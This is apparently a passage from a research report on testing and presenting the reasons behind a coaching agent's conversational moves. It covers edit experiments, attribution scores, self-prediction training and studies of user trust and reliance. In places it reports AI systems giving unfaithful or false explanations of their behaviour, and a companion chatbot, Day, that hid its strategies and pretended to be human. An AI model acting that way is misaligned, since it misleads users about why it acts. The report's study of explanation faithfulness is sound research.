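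Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured results of the edits rather than the investigator's explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They count an edit as having an effect if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change is 15 points or less. They leave out the results in between. A full investigation costs one or two dollars, so a developer could afford one for a move that many users complain about, though perhaps not for every time a user asks why.

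### Testing the turn from rent to feelings

The same procedure works for the coaching agent. The counts in this example are invented. To sort the replies, the developer first needs a fixed question that works for every version of the conversation, such as "Does the agent ask how the user feels about moving?" "Does the agent leave the subject of rent?" would be a poor choice, because the agent can't leave a subject that an edit has removed.

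| Conversation | Replies that turn to feelings |
|---|---|
| Original | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Talk of rent cut | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| City renamed | 23 of 30 (77%) |

Cutting the talk of rent lowers the rate by 63 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20. This is a clear effect by Karvonen and colleagues' standard. Renaming the city lowers the rate by 3 points, with a margin of about 21. The name therefore has no large effect, but 30 replies are too few to rule out a small one.

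These counts support the explanation "I turned to feelings because of what you said about rent" and are evidence against "I asked because moving to Manchester in particular is a big step." If the agent gave the second explanation when the user asked, the developer would have good reason to call it unfaithful, even if it sounded sensible.

The counts do not support anything more specific about the rent. The agent may have reacted to how much the user said about money, to the absence of feelings, or to a worried tone. It may even have reacted to the number of messages, since cutting the rent also made the conversation shorter. Karvonen and colleagues exclude edits that change several things at once for this reason. The developer can separate the possibilities with narrower edits, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

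| Edit | "You said a lot about money" | "You hadn't mentioned feelings" | "You sounded worried" | "It was your sixth message" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the rent with calm remarks about the new job, message for message | Falls | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| Add a remark about feelings to an existing message | Stays | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| Keep the facts about rent but make the tone neutral | Stays | Stays | Falls | Stays |
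| Put the same content into three messages | Stays | Stays | Stays | Falls |

"Falls" and "stays" refer to how often the agent turns to feelings. The table assumes that only one explanation is true. If the amount of money talk and the worried tone are each enough to trigger the move, making the tone neutral would change nothing, and the developer might wrongly conclude that tone doesn't matter. To avoid this mistake, the developer can make some edits together as well as separately.

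Herrewijnen and colleagues have several objections to tests of this sort. Models give different replies to the same input, though collecting 30 replies for each version allows for this. Models can also react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma. The renamed city helps here, because the agent's behaviour stayed roughly the same after that irrelevant edit. Testing a few rewordings of the rent messages would make the check stronger.

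Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that edits can produce unnatural text and the model may respond to the unnaturalness. If the developer cuts the messages about rent but leaves "and would I get it back?", which referred to the deposit, the agent may ask what the user means. The agent would then turn to feelings less often, but for a reason unrelated to rent, so someone has to read the replies as well as count them.

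Even a well-designed test only partly explains why the agent made a move. It identifies what triggered the move but not its purpose, so it can't confirm that the agent changed the subject "so that you don't decide on cost alone". It also doesn't show what in training gave the agent this tendency, or how the model's internal processing turns talk of rent into a question about feelings. The test measures only how often the agent makes the move. The agent turned to feelings in 24 of 30 replies to the original conversation, and in 5 of 30 without any talk of rent. These results support telling the user that the talk of rent made the question much more likely, but not that the agent would never have asked it otherwise.

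### Scoring the influence of every message

A developer who has no particular suspicion can start with an attribution method, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, adapted such methods to dialogue. Their method, LERG, scores every pair of an input segment and a response segment. One version builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players:

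Φᵢⱼ = E[log P(*y*ⱼ | *x̃* + *x*ᵢ, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁) − log P(*y*ⱼ | *x̃*, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁)]

Here *x*ᵢ is a segment of the input, *y*ⱼ is a segment of the response, and *x̃* is a random selection of the other input segments. The program measures the probability the model assigns to *y*ⱼ, given the response up to that point, with and without *x*ᵢ in the input. It repeats this for many random selections, and E is the average. Suppose the word "feel" has a probability of 0.30 when a message about the deposit is present and 0.06 when it is missing. The difference in logarithms is 1.6, and the message's score for "feel" is the average of such differences.

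Using logarithms makes the scores comparable across the words in the response. With plain differences, a word could seem the most affected just because its probability started higher and could fall further. LERG's other version resembles LIME, a common method for explaining classifiers. It fits a simple formula that predicts what fraction of its original probability each word keeps, given which segments are present.

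To check the scores, Tuan and colleagues removed the top-scoring input segments and tested whether the model then gave the response a much lower probability, which would suggest the segments were necessary. They also kept only those segments and tested whether the response remained fairly probable, which would suggest they were sufficient. Finally, they showed people only the top-scoring segments and asked them to pick the right response from several. LERG did better than the older methods by 4.4 to 12.8 per cent on these tests.

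The study scored responses that people had written, so a developer would need to score the agent's own reply instead. A more basic limitation is that the scores are for words, while the user is asking about a move. If the agent says, "Let's leave the rent and talk about how you feel about moving", the earlier messages about rent will get a high score for the word "rent" almost regardless of why the agent changed the subject. The score for "feel" is more relevant, but the agent could have made the same move by asking, "What would you miss?" Attribution is more useful for deciding which messages to edit first, and counting the agent's moves after each edit answers the user's question better.

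### Predicting the result without a rerun

Generating thirty replies for each of several edits takes too long while a user waits, so it would help to predict the result without running the test. Karvonen and colleagues tried two approaches. The first was to examine the target model's internal activity. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the target model's behaviour, and asked it for the probability that the claim was true. Claude gave one estimate from the conversation alone and another with access to one of three tools for reading the internal activity.

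The three tools were a natural language autoencoder of the kind described earlier, which turns internal activity into text; an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activity; and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity into features with short descriptions. None of them improved the predictions. The researchers measured accuracy by how reliably the predictor ranked true claims above false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Gemma 3 27B, access to a tool changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings they used, and every change was within the noise.

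The tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's text stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect. For the coaching agent, such a tool might report that the model is processing rent, worry and feelings without identifying which prompted the question. The same kinds of tool have helped researchers uncover behaviour that others had deliberately trained into a model, where the hidden content stands out because nothing in the conversation accounts for it. Karvonen and colleagues also used the tools only to read the model's internal activity. Altering that activity, as the developer does when replacing a learned vector, is closer to running the experiment.

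The second approach trained the model to predict its own behaviour. After one of its replies, the model saw a proposed edit and had to predict, yes or no, whether the edit would have changed its behaviour. The correct answers came from CHIVE's experiments. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 22,000 investigations by Claude Opus, and had the much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself.

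After training, both models did substantially better on investigations they had not seen, performing about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation. They also improved on other kinds of material, including simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and planted hints similar to Mehta's, which were not used in training.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at saying whether a planted hint had influenced its answer rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but the smaller model did not improve. On the unseen investigations, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were confident but often wrong about which specific edits would change the behaviour. A coaching agent with this training might wrongly tell the user, "If you hadn't mentioned the deposit, I'd have stayed with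 the rent."

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict itself better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign that either had special access to its own workings.

This seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that self-explanations beat those of other models, but the comparisons differ. In their study, the other model was explaining its own answer and had learned nothing about the model it stood in for. A model that gives weight to age when it diagnoses patients may also tend to mention age when it explains a diagnosis, without observing its own processing. If that is why self-explanations had a small advantage, an outside model with enough examples of the agent's behaviour could do just as well.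 The developer could then train a separate model to answer the user's "why?" and leave the agent unchanged.

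## Presenting the reason to the user

Even if the developer's tests confirm why the coaching agent turned from rent to feelings, the developer still has to decide what to tell the user and when. The agent could announce the change of subject beforehand, explain it in the same message, or wait until the user asks. It could give the purpose of the move or describe the process behind it. It could also show the user the pattern it has found and ask where to go next. The agent in this example resembles Reflecti-Mate, which is a good case for comparing these options because its rule is simple and its designers have tried asking users about it.

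### What a simple rule can explain

Reflecti-Mate calculates each category's coverage by adding its number of thoughts to its number of elaborations. To broaden the conversation, the agent turns to the category with the lowest coverage. To deepen it, the agent divides each category's coverage by its number of thoughts to get an average depth, then follows up on the least developed thought in the category with the lowest average. The table applies both calculations to a variant of the rent example.

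| Category | Thoughts | Elaborations | Coverage | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical matters | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Past experience | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Feelings | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |

The agent asks about feelings to broaden the conversation, but it would have asked about the user's past experience to deepen it. Given these scores, it would not ask about the rent in either case. If the user asks, "Why not stay with the rent?", the agent can truthfully answer that practical matters have had the most attention and that the user has developed them more fully than past experience.

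Tarvirdians and colleagues designed the agent to rely mostly on the scores, but also to avoid repeating questions, give lower priority to thoughts that drew short answers before, and prefer to stay in the same category from one turn to the next. A complete record of a move would include these influences.

The agent also has to save the scores when it makes the move. If the user answers the question about feelings with one new thought and one elaboration, the coverage of feelings rises to 4, and past experience becomes the least covered category with 3. An explanation based on the new scores would give a false reason for the earlier move.

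The wording of the question has a separate explanation. When Reflecti-Mate broadens the conversation, it picks from a short list of prepared questions, including one about the user's "gut feelings". A language model writes only the follow-ups that deepen a thought. If a user asks why the agent mentioned their gut, the true answer is that the designers wrote that question for all users.

### Asking users about the pattern

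In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians and colleagues replaced the agent's silent changes of subject with a short exchange in a side panel. Each exchange had three steps:

1. The agent described the pattern it had found and asked whether the user recognised it. Users who disagreed could describe the pattern they saw instead.
2. The agent asked whether they had a feeling for why the pattern had arisen.
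3. The agent asked what they would like to explore next. The options described the topics in plain language, and the last one was to end the conversation.

The agent never revealed which direction it would have taken. This kept its preference from influencing the users' choices, but it made the explanation incomplete, since users learned what the agent had noticed but not what it had planned to do about it. The results show how well the agent's reading fitted the users, but not whether the exchange made them trust it more, because the study did not measure trust.

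One researcher sorted the users' answers to the second question into nine kinds of reason. The table shows each kind's share of the 232 moments and how often users who gave that reason then chose the agent's intended direction.

| Kind of reason | What users said | Share | Chose the agent's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate prioritisation | This side of the decision matters most | 27.6% | 52% |
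| Self-diagnosed focus | A personal tendency, with an account of how it works | 19.8% | 41% |
| Emotional driver | An emotion, such as guilt, without further analysis | 13.8% | 38% |
| Nature of the decision | Circumstances, such as having to pay bills | 11.2% | 42% |
| Thinking style | A habitual way of thinking | 8.6% | 55% |
| No accessible reason | They did not know | 6.9% | 38% |
| The interaction itself | The agent's questions had led them there | 6.5% | 60% |
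| Pattern disputed | The agent had misread them | 3.9% | 22% |
| No interpretation | More about the decision itself | 1.7% | 50% |

In the 127 moments when users did not choose the agent's direction, they moved to a different neglected topic (45.7 per cent) slightly more often than they stayed with the topic they had already covered most (41.7 per cent). They ended the conversation in the remaining 12.6 per cent. Counting the moments when they followed the agent, users stayed with their most-covered topic less than a quarter of the time.

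Tarvirdians and colleagues suggest that the agent's observation encouraged users to broaden their thinking, because 74.4 per cent of the choices that continued the conversation led away from the dominant topic. This is weak evidence, since random choices would do so about 67 per cent of the time if all three topics were on offer. The study also had no comparison group that chose a topic without first seeing the observation.

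They also suggest that how likely users are to follow the agent depends on their reasons. The percentages in the last column vary, but most of the groups are small. The lowest percentage comes from nine moments and the highest from fifteen. Even if the reasons made no difference, variation this large would arise by chance more than half the time.

The categories are also uncertain. Four language models sorted the same answers using the researcher's definitions. Their agreement with the researcher, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.42 and 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model that agreed best gave the same label as the researcher in 119 of 199 moments. It did especially poorly on reasons about the nature of the decision, labelling 12 of those 22 as deliberate prioritisation. An agent that chose its next move based on the kind of reason the user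 gave would have to make the same distinctions, and would probably make many of the same mistakes.

### A true explanation of a wrong reading

An agent that follows the coverage rule can truthfully say, "Feelings have come up least, so I turned to them." But the rule is based on the assumption that the user has neglected any topic with low coverage, which may be false. One user in the study, who was deciding whether to have a child, explained that they had no past experience of wanting one. The agent could correctly count how few of their thoughts were about experience and still be wrong to treat this as a gap.

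The count can also be wrong. A language model divides each message into thoughts and sorts them into categories, so it might put "I'm scared of losing the deposit" under practical matters. Showing users the pattern gives them a chance to catch such errors. In the study, everyone recognised the pattern when the agent reported that one category dominated. All 25 failures to recognise a pattern occurred when the agent reported something more complicated, that it had asked about one category and the user had kept answering with another.

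The agent has to ask the user whether a topic has really been neglected. It could combine an explanation with a question: "You've said a lot about costs and little about how you feel, so I was going to ask about that. Have you already thought it through?" This tells the user what the agent noticed and what it plans to do, and lets them correct the assumption that connects the two. Unlike the exchange in the study, it also reveals the agent's preference, which may lead some users to go along with that preference.

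The user's answer may not be right either. Tarvirdians and colleagues note that people's reports of their own reasons can be rationalisations, and that the agent's questions may have led users to see patterns they would not otherwise have noticed. A user who says that money matters most may be avoiding an uncomfortable subject. If the agent always defers to such answers, it can no longer bring up things the user has overlooked, as its designers intended.

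### Explaining before the reply

If the agent explains a move before making it, the user can object in time. The explanation, true or not, also affects how the user sees what follows. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, studied this with a chatbot that gave advice on habits and difficult feelings. For five seconds before each reply, some users saw a statement of the chatbot's aims that stressed either emotional support or expert guidance. Others saw none.

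Users found the chatbot warm and caring after the emotional statements, and competent and trustworthy after the ones about expertise. Without a statement, they found it less engaging and thought it was making little effort. However, the program used the same prompt to generate the advice in every condition, so the statements were plausible-sounding justifications that did not determine the reply.

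Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024), in *Explaining the Wait*, found a more limited effect when they explained a chatbot's speed. In their main experiment, 194 people watched videos of a chatbot answering questions about astronomy. It replied either almost instantly or after a delay (about four seconds in one example) that depended on the length and complexity of the answer. Half the videos included a message before each answer. The instant chatbot wrote that it was searching its knowledge base, and the slower one that it was generating the answer with its latest AI model. Zhang and colleagues call these messages justifications, but in this report's terms they are transparency explanations because they describe a process.

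With instant replies, the message raised average trust from 5.58 to 6.04 on a seven-point scale. With delayed replies, trust was 5.91 without the message and 5.81 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect a chatbot to take time to generate an answer, so only the instant reply needed explaining. The difference in the message's effect between the two speeds was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the participants were watching someone else's conversation. If the result holds, it favours explaining only moves that users don't expect, such as the turn from rent to feelings, and not routine ones like another question about the deposit.

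Across both speeds, people who saw a message also rated the chatbot as more transparent, at 3.84 out of 7 compared with 3.30 for those who saw none. But the researchers had prepared all the answers in advance, so the slower chatbot's message about generating them was false. They say such messages need not reflect how the system works. This illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's point that users' ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful.

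The style of the message also matters. In a preliminary test with ten students, messages that used "I" and gave some detail did best. A humorous version, in which the chatbot compared itself to a witty librarian, made some students feel that it was insincere or hiding something.

### Explaining on request

If the agent explains a move only when asked, users who don't need a reason can carry on without interruption. For example, when the spreadsheet chatbots in *ChatrEx* (Khurana, Alamzadeh and Chilana, 2021) couldn't carry out a request, they showed an error message, and the user could then call up a step-by-step explanation of the failure. If someone had asked for a graph of the Euclidean distance between two columns, the explanation marked in green the parts of the request that the chatbot had understood, marked in red the part it couldn't handle, and suggested alternatives.

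Fourteen people tried four chatbots. One gave its explanation in the chat window, and another gave a tour laid over the spreadsheet. A third only highlighted the words it had and hadn't understood, and the last gave links to web pages without an explanation.

| Number of users, out of 14 | In the chat | Tour | Highlighted words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found it useful | 11 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
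| Said it helped them see why the request failed | 13 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Ranked it as more trustworthy | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Users could scroll back through the explanation in the chat, while some felt the tour took over the screen. The differences from the simpler chatbots are large, but the study was small and the failures were simulated. The researchers asked participants to call up the explanations, so the results do not show how often people would call them up on their own. The significance tests treat the 56 ratings of each quality as if they came from 56 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

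Giving explanations when the user asks also suits failed requests, because the user sees an error message and knows that something needs explaining. A badly chosen change of subject comes with no such signal, and a user who doesn't notice it won't ask.

Even users who want an explanation may struggle to get one. Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, watched seven people use a chatbot that helped them choose a laptop and could explain its ranking on request. Several liked the idea of the explanation, but the explanation feature caused the study's most severe usability problem.

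### Answering the question the user has in mind

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built a system that answers contrastive questions about plans, such as why a plan leaves out something the user wants. In their small example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match both have to happen in the evening. The program looks for two things:

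- the smallest sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, which here is dinner and the match
- the smallest sets of goals that the parent could drop to make the rest possible, which here is either dinner or the match

Suppose the current plan includes the match but not dinner. If the parent asks "Why not dinner?", the program uses the first list to answer that dinner conflicts with the match. If the parent asks how to fit dinner in, it uses the second list to answer that they would have to cancel the match. If the parent asks "What if I insist on dinner?", the program does the same calculation as for the "why not" question and changes only the wording of the answer.

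Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 people with a harder version of this task, which had 19 goals and 224 conflicts. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the highest-scoring plan they could. One group chose questions from a fixed menu and received answers built from templates. The other could type questions into a chat, where language models translated between everyday language and the program's formal terms.

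The chat group found the explanations significantly more helpful, but did not score significantly higher. Its members averaged 20.8 points out of 27, compared with 20.5 in the other group, and both groups took about 14 minutes. Within the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33). The answers may have helped them, or more motivated people may have both asked more questions and tried harder.

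Many people in a pilot study had found it hard to think of questions, so the chat suggested one to three at each step. Users chose 62 per cent of their questions from these suggestions. Half of the conversations ended after one question and answer, which suggests that a short first answer with the option to ask more would suit many people. After changing the subject, a coaching agent could offer two buttons, "Why not stay with the rent?" and "Why feelings?", and answer each in a sentence. It would explain for the first that practical matters have had the most attention, and for the second that feelings have had the least. Cohen and Galescu's assistant Eva keeps its answers short by leaving out goals that the user already knows about.

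Translating a reason into everyday language can introduce errors. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions and found that their system had interpreted 91 correctly, but they did not check whether its summaries of the program's answers were accurate. If a language model rewords the coverage rule's reason as "You seem to be avoiding your feelings", it adds a claim about the user that the scores do not support.

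### Interruptions, and users who steer around the agent

Asking users to interpret every pattern takes a lot of their time. Tarvirdians and colleagues' study had 232 exchanges, nearly four per person. Each exchange included three questions, so each user faced about eleven questions on top of the conversation itself. Sixty-two exchanges came at the start, and the other 170 interrupted the conversation.

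The agent had also done well without any explanations. In the original Reflecti-Mate study, 128 people used either the silent agent or a language model with similar instructions but no coverage scores. Among users of the silent agent, 72 per cent agreed that its questions helped them combine "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44 per cent for the other version. Nobody has yet compared the silent agent with the one that asks, so it is unknown whether the interruptions are worthwhile. An agent could have the full exchange only at the start of a session and later ask a single question before it changes the subject. One sentence at the outset would be enough to prevent some misunderstandings. Ten people in the 128-person study were frustrated because they had expected advice, which neither version was designed to give.

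Explanations can also change how people behave towards the agent. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 people chat for several weeks with a companion chatbot called Day. Day had instructions to pursue topics in depth at some times and to change the subject often at others. Participants did not know this until a final interview, when the researchers showed them Day's instructions, its goals for each conversation and its psychological profile of them.

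Participants differed widely on whether they wanted Day's behaviour explained. One, who called Day the "mastermind" of their conversations, thought that seeing its plan would have helped her organise her replies. Another was not interested, and said that nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use it. A third preferred not to know, because he would have kept looking for "hooks" in what Day wrote. Day stopped probing one participant because it had been instructed not to dig deeper, but she believed it had learned her preferences. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, so Day's behaviour sometimes changed suddenly because of the schedule.

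Yun and colleagues recommend "translucent design", which lets users view and adjust the agent's current strategy when they want to, but they did not test it. Their participants saw everything at once, after the conversations were over, and Day had also pretended to be human, which several disliked. A one-sentence reason for a single move might provoke a milder reaction.

Some participants had tried to take control long before they learned about the strategies. One answered Day's questions with questions of her own to make Day work for her. A user who knows the coverage rule could also try to steer the agent by making a few token remarks about feelings. In the worked example, two such remarks would raise the count for feelings from 2 to 4, and the agent would turn to past experience instead. To make practical matters the least covered category, the user would need at least 15 extra remarks,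 seven about past experience and eight about feelings. Token remarks would then make up most of the agent's information about what the user thinks.

A button marked "Stay with this topic" would be easier for the user and would keep the scores accurate. Twelve of the 22 participants in Yun and colleagues' study wanted controls like this, for example to stop Day from probing so deeply when they were tired.

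## Measuring understanding, trust and reliance

A good explanation of an agent's moves should help the user judge when to rely on the agent. Researchers test this with trust questionnaires, counts of how often people follow the agent's advice, confidence ratings, and tests of whether people can predict what the agent will do. These measures often give conflicting results for the same explanation.

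### Trust questionnaires

The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most often dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it for automated systems in general. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the AI", and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so some researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12.

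Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether trust and distrust should be scored separately. Each of 1,485 people watched a video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot answered that the sky is brown. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the ratings better than a single score, although the two-score model missed some of the usual benchmarks for a good fit.

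If an explanation raises both trust and distrust, a single combined score can obscure those effects. Suppose the coaching agent tells a user that it keeps count of what they talk about. The user may trust it more for being open but also distrust it more for counting. If the average trust rating rises from 4 to 5 and the average distrust rating from 2 to 3, the combined score rises only from 4.8 to 5.0.

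Questionnaires also don't show what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred a language model's advice about donating money over a human's. But they gave similar amounts whether they got advice from the model, a human or no one. The two kinds of adviser suggested almost the same sum on average (about £36), which may be why the type of adviser made no difference.

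### Following right and wrong advice

In a hypothetical example, an agent gives advice on 100 two-option questions and is right on 70 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 50 of 70 (71%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 of 30 (40%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 31 points | 10 points |
| All advice followed | 62 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
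| Correct decisions | 68 of 100 | 69 of 100 |

When there are only two options, a user who rejects wrong advice decides correctly. Users are therefore right 68 times without explanations (50 + 18) and 69 times with them (63 + 6).

Users relied on the agent more and made slightly better decisions, but they also accepted twice as much wrong advice as before and became much worse at telling it from right advice. If they had accepted all the advice without reading it, they would have made 70 correct decisions, more than they actually did. A report could truthfully mention only the increased reliance and the better decisions. If a questionnaire score had also gone up, the headline would probably be "increased trust".

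The one-point gain also depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose users followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the table. If the agent was right only half the time, explanations would lower the number of correct decisions from about 66 to 55. If it was right 90 per cent of the time, they would raise the number from about 70 to 83. A study with a very accurate agent can therefore make explanations look helpful even if they only persuade users to follow the agent's advice, right or wrong.

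In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the worked example, it rises from 19 per cent (12 of 62) to 28 per cent (24 of 87). People who reject nearly everything can also have low false trust, so a study should also report how much of the right advice participants accepted.

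Someone who follows advice may simply have agreed with it already. To allow for this, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included a version in which people answered once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures that count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differed:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / (switches to right advice + refusals of right advice)

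relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / (refusals of wrong advice + switches to wrong advice)

Suppose users' first answers differed from 30 of the 70 right pieces of advice and 24 of the 30 wrong ones, and that users never abandoned an answer the agent agreed with. Without explanations, they switched to the right advice in 10 of 30 cases (33 per cent) and kept their own right answer in 18 of 24 (75 per cent). With explanations, they switched to the right advice in 23 of 30 cases (77 per cent) and kept their own right answer in 6 of 24 (25 per cent). In both conditions, users had already made the same mistake as the agent in six of the cases where they followed wrong advice.

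These measures suit single questions better than long conversations. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that reliance can build up over many turns, with no clear moment when the user accepts or rejects anything. A user who refuses to discuss feelings may still start to see the move as an emotional decision. Logs don't establish whether this has happened, because they contain what users write next but little about what users believe or later decide, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes.

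### Changes in confidence

Researchers can use before-and-after ratings like those Jones and colleagues collected to calculate a single measure of influence, the change in the probability that the person gives to the agent's answer. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of A gives B a probability of 10 per cent. If the agent argues for B and the person is then only 60 per cent sure of A, they have moved 30 points towards the agent. If they switch to B and are 60 per cent sure of it, they have moved 50 points.

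A change in confidence is only an improvement if accuracy changes with it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. The participants then saw the model's explanation and predicted again. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Some of the added confidence may have come from a second look at the question, but the study had no group that got a second look without an explanation, so it couldn't measure how much.

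Users' confidence that they can judge when to rely on a system is separate from their trust in it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, people who read messages about the risks of using language models for health questions trusted the models less than people who didn't (2.73 compared with 3.13 out of 5), but felt no more able to decide when to rely on them. Such messages may make users warier of correct and incorrect advice alike.

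### Predicting the agent's next move

Mayne and colleagues ran a prediction test with language models as the predictors. Researchers can also use this test to find out whether users understand a dialogue agent, by giving users a new conversation and asking them what the agent will do next.

The new conversation has to be one where a wrong idea of the agent leads to a wrong prediction. Suppose the coaching agent has told a user, "Feelings had come up least, so I turned to them." A user who has learned only that the agent tends to ask about feelings will predict correctly in a second conversation about rent, but wrongly in one about missing friends, where a user who has understood the rule will expect a question about practical matters. Hong and Roth's participants often assumed that the model would repeat its first answer. On one type of question, they were right 82 per cent of the time before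 they saw an explanation, which left little room for improvement.

Nobody can predict an agent's exact words. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore broke each explanation into separate points and checked how many appeared in the model's next output. When explanations were written after the output they explained, 89 per cent of the points appeared for news summaries and 59 per cent for medical suggestions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) suggests mixing the model's real output with fakes and asking people to pick out the real one. For a dialogue agent, the fakes should make different moves in the same style, so that users can't recognise the real reply by its tone.

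Randomness limits how accurate these predictions can be, as it did in Mayne and colleagues' study. If the agent turns to feelings in 80 per cent of reruns, the developer should compare users' accuracy with 80 per cent, not 100. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its success rate over repeated runs. The same formula works for a move if *p* is the share of reruns in which the agent makes it. The score is 1 if the agent always or never makes the move, 0 if it does so half the time, and 0.36 if it does so 80 per cent of the time.

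Asking people which explanation they find more helpful is easier, but it can give a different result. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 29 people predict the moves of a simulated search-and-rescue agent. Participants predicted much better with explanations drawn from a decision tree that imitated the agent than with explanations drawn from samples of its behaviour, but they did not clearly prefer the decision-tree explanations. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but said they had still liked it as much or more. Participants also did not reliably spot false statements.

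Researchers can also ask users to predict when a system will fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught 20 people where a language model tends to go wrong, and 18 of them became better at predicting its failures. An earlier study of the same teaching had found no benefit, because it measured whether people's final answers were correct, and someone who knows not to use the model for a question may still not know the answer.

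### What counts as a badly chosen move

The worked example assumes a list of correct answers, and no such list exists for a conversational move such as "Let's leave the rent and talk about how you feel about moving." Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome instead. On this view, people over-rely if they rely on the model and don't get the result they wanted. They under-rely if they miss a result they would have got by relying on the model. For personal advice, the outcome may take days or weeks to appear.

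Outcomes are a poor guide to any single move. The user might think the decision through carefully, take the job and lose it when the company closes. Nobody can observe what would have happened to that user if the agent had kept discussing the rent. Outcomes are more useful for comparing large groups of users who used different versions of the agent.

Researchers need to set a criterion for judging single moves before the study. Some errors are easy to define, such as asking for information the user has already given, or reopening a subject the user has asked to leave. For less obvious cases, several experienced coaches could read the conversation up to the move and rate the move as sound or poor. They should not see the agent's explanation, because a persuasive reason can make a poor move look sensible. Researchers could then count a move as an error if most coaches reject it, and leave out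 moves the coaches disagree about.

The user's own preference is worth recording separately, because it may differ from the coaches' verdict. With both records, researchers can compare how often users go along with sound moves and with poor ones, as in the worked example. They also have to define what counts as going along, because a user who replies "fine, I suppose" and goes back to talking about the deposit has answered the question without accepting the change of subject.

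### Designing a study of explained moves

The surest way to know which moves are errors is to plant them. Researchers could plant an error that users can see by asking participants to tell the agent early on that they have already settled how they feel, then having the agent ask about feelings anyway. They could plant one that users can't see by giving the agent a listing that shows the rent will rise after six months, then having it leave the subject without mentioning the increase. Palod and colleagues made errors hard to see by giving high-school graduates exam problems that most could follow but not solve. They also asked participants whether they could solve each problem, because some people know more than researchers expect. A study of moves should likewise ask participants at the end whether they noticed the error.

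Participants then need to receive different explanations of the same move. In this example, the agent's rule is to turn to whatever has come up least.

| Group | What the agent writes about its move |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Empty | "I asked about your feelings because I wanted to hear about them." |
| Unfaithful | "You sounded worried, so I asked about your feelings." |
| Faithful | "Feelings had come up least, so I asked about them." |

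If the empty explanation restores as much trust as the faithful one, users are responding to the courtesy of being given an explanation rather than to its content. Palod and colleagues had a group without explanations but none with empty ones, so their study can't separate the effect of courtesy from that of content. If the faithful and unfaithful explanations restore trust equally, the truth of the stated reason makes no difference to trust. The unfaithful group requires deceiving participants. Jones and colleagues also had to mislead their participants, and they warned them of this in the consent form and promised a full account afterwards.

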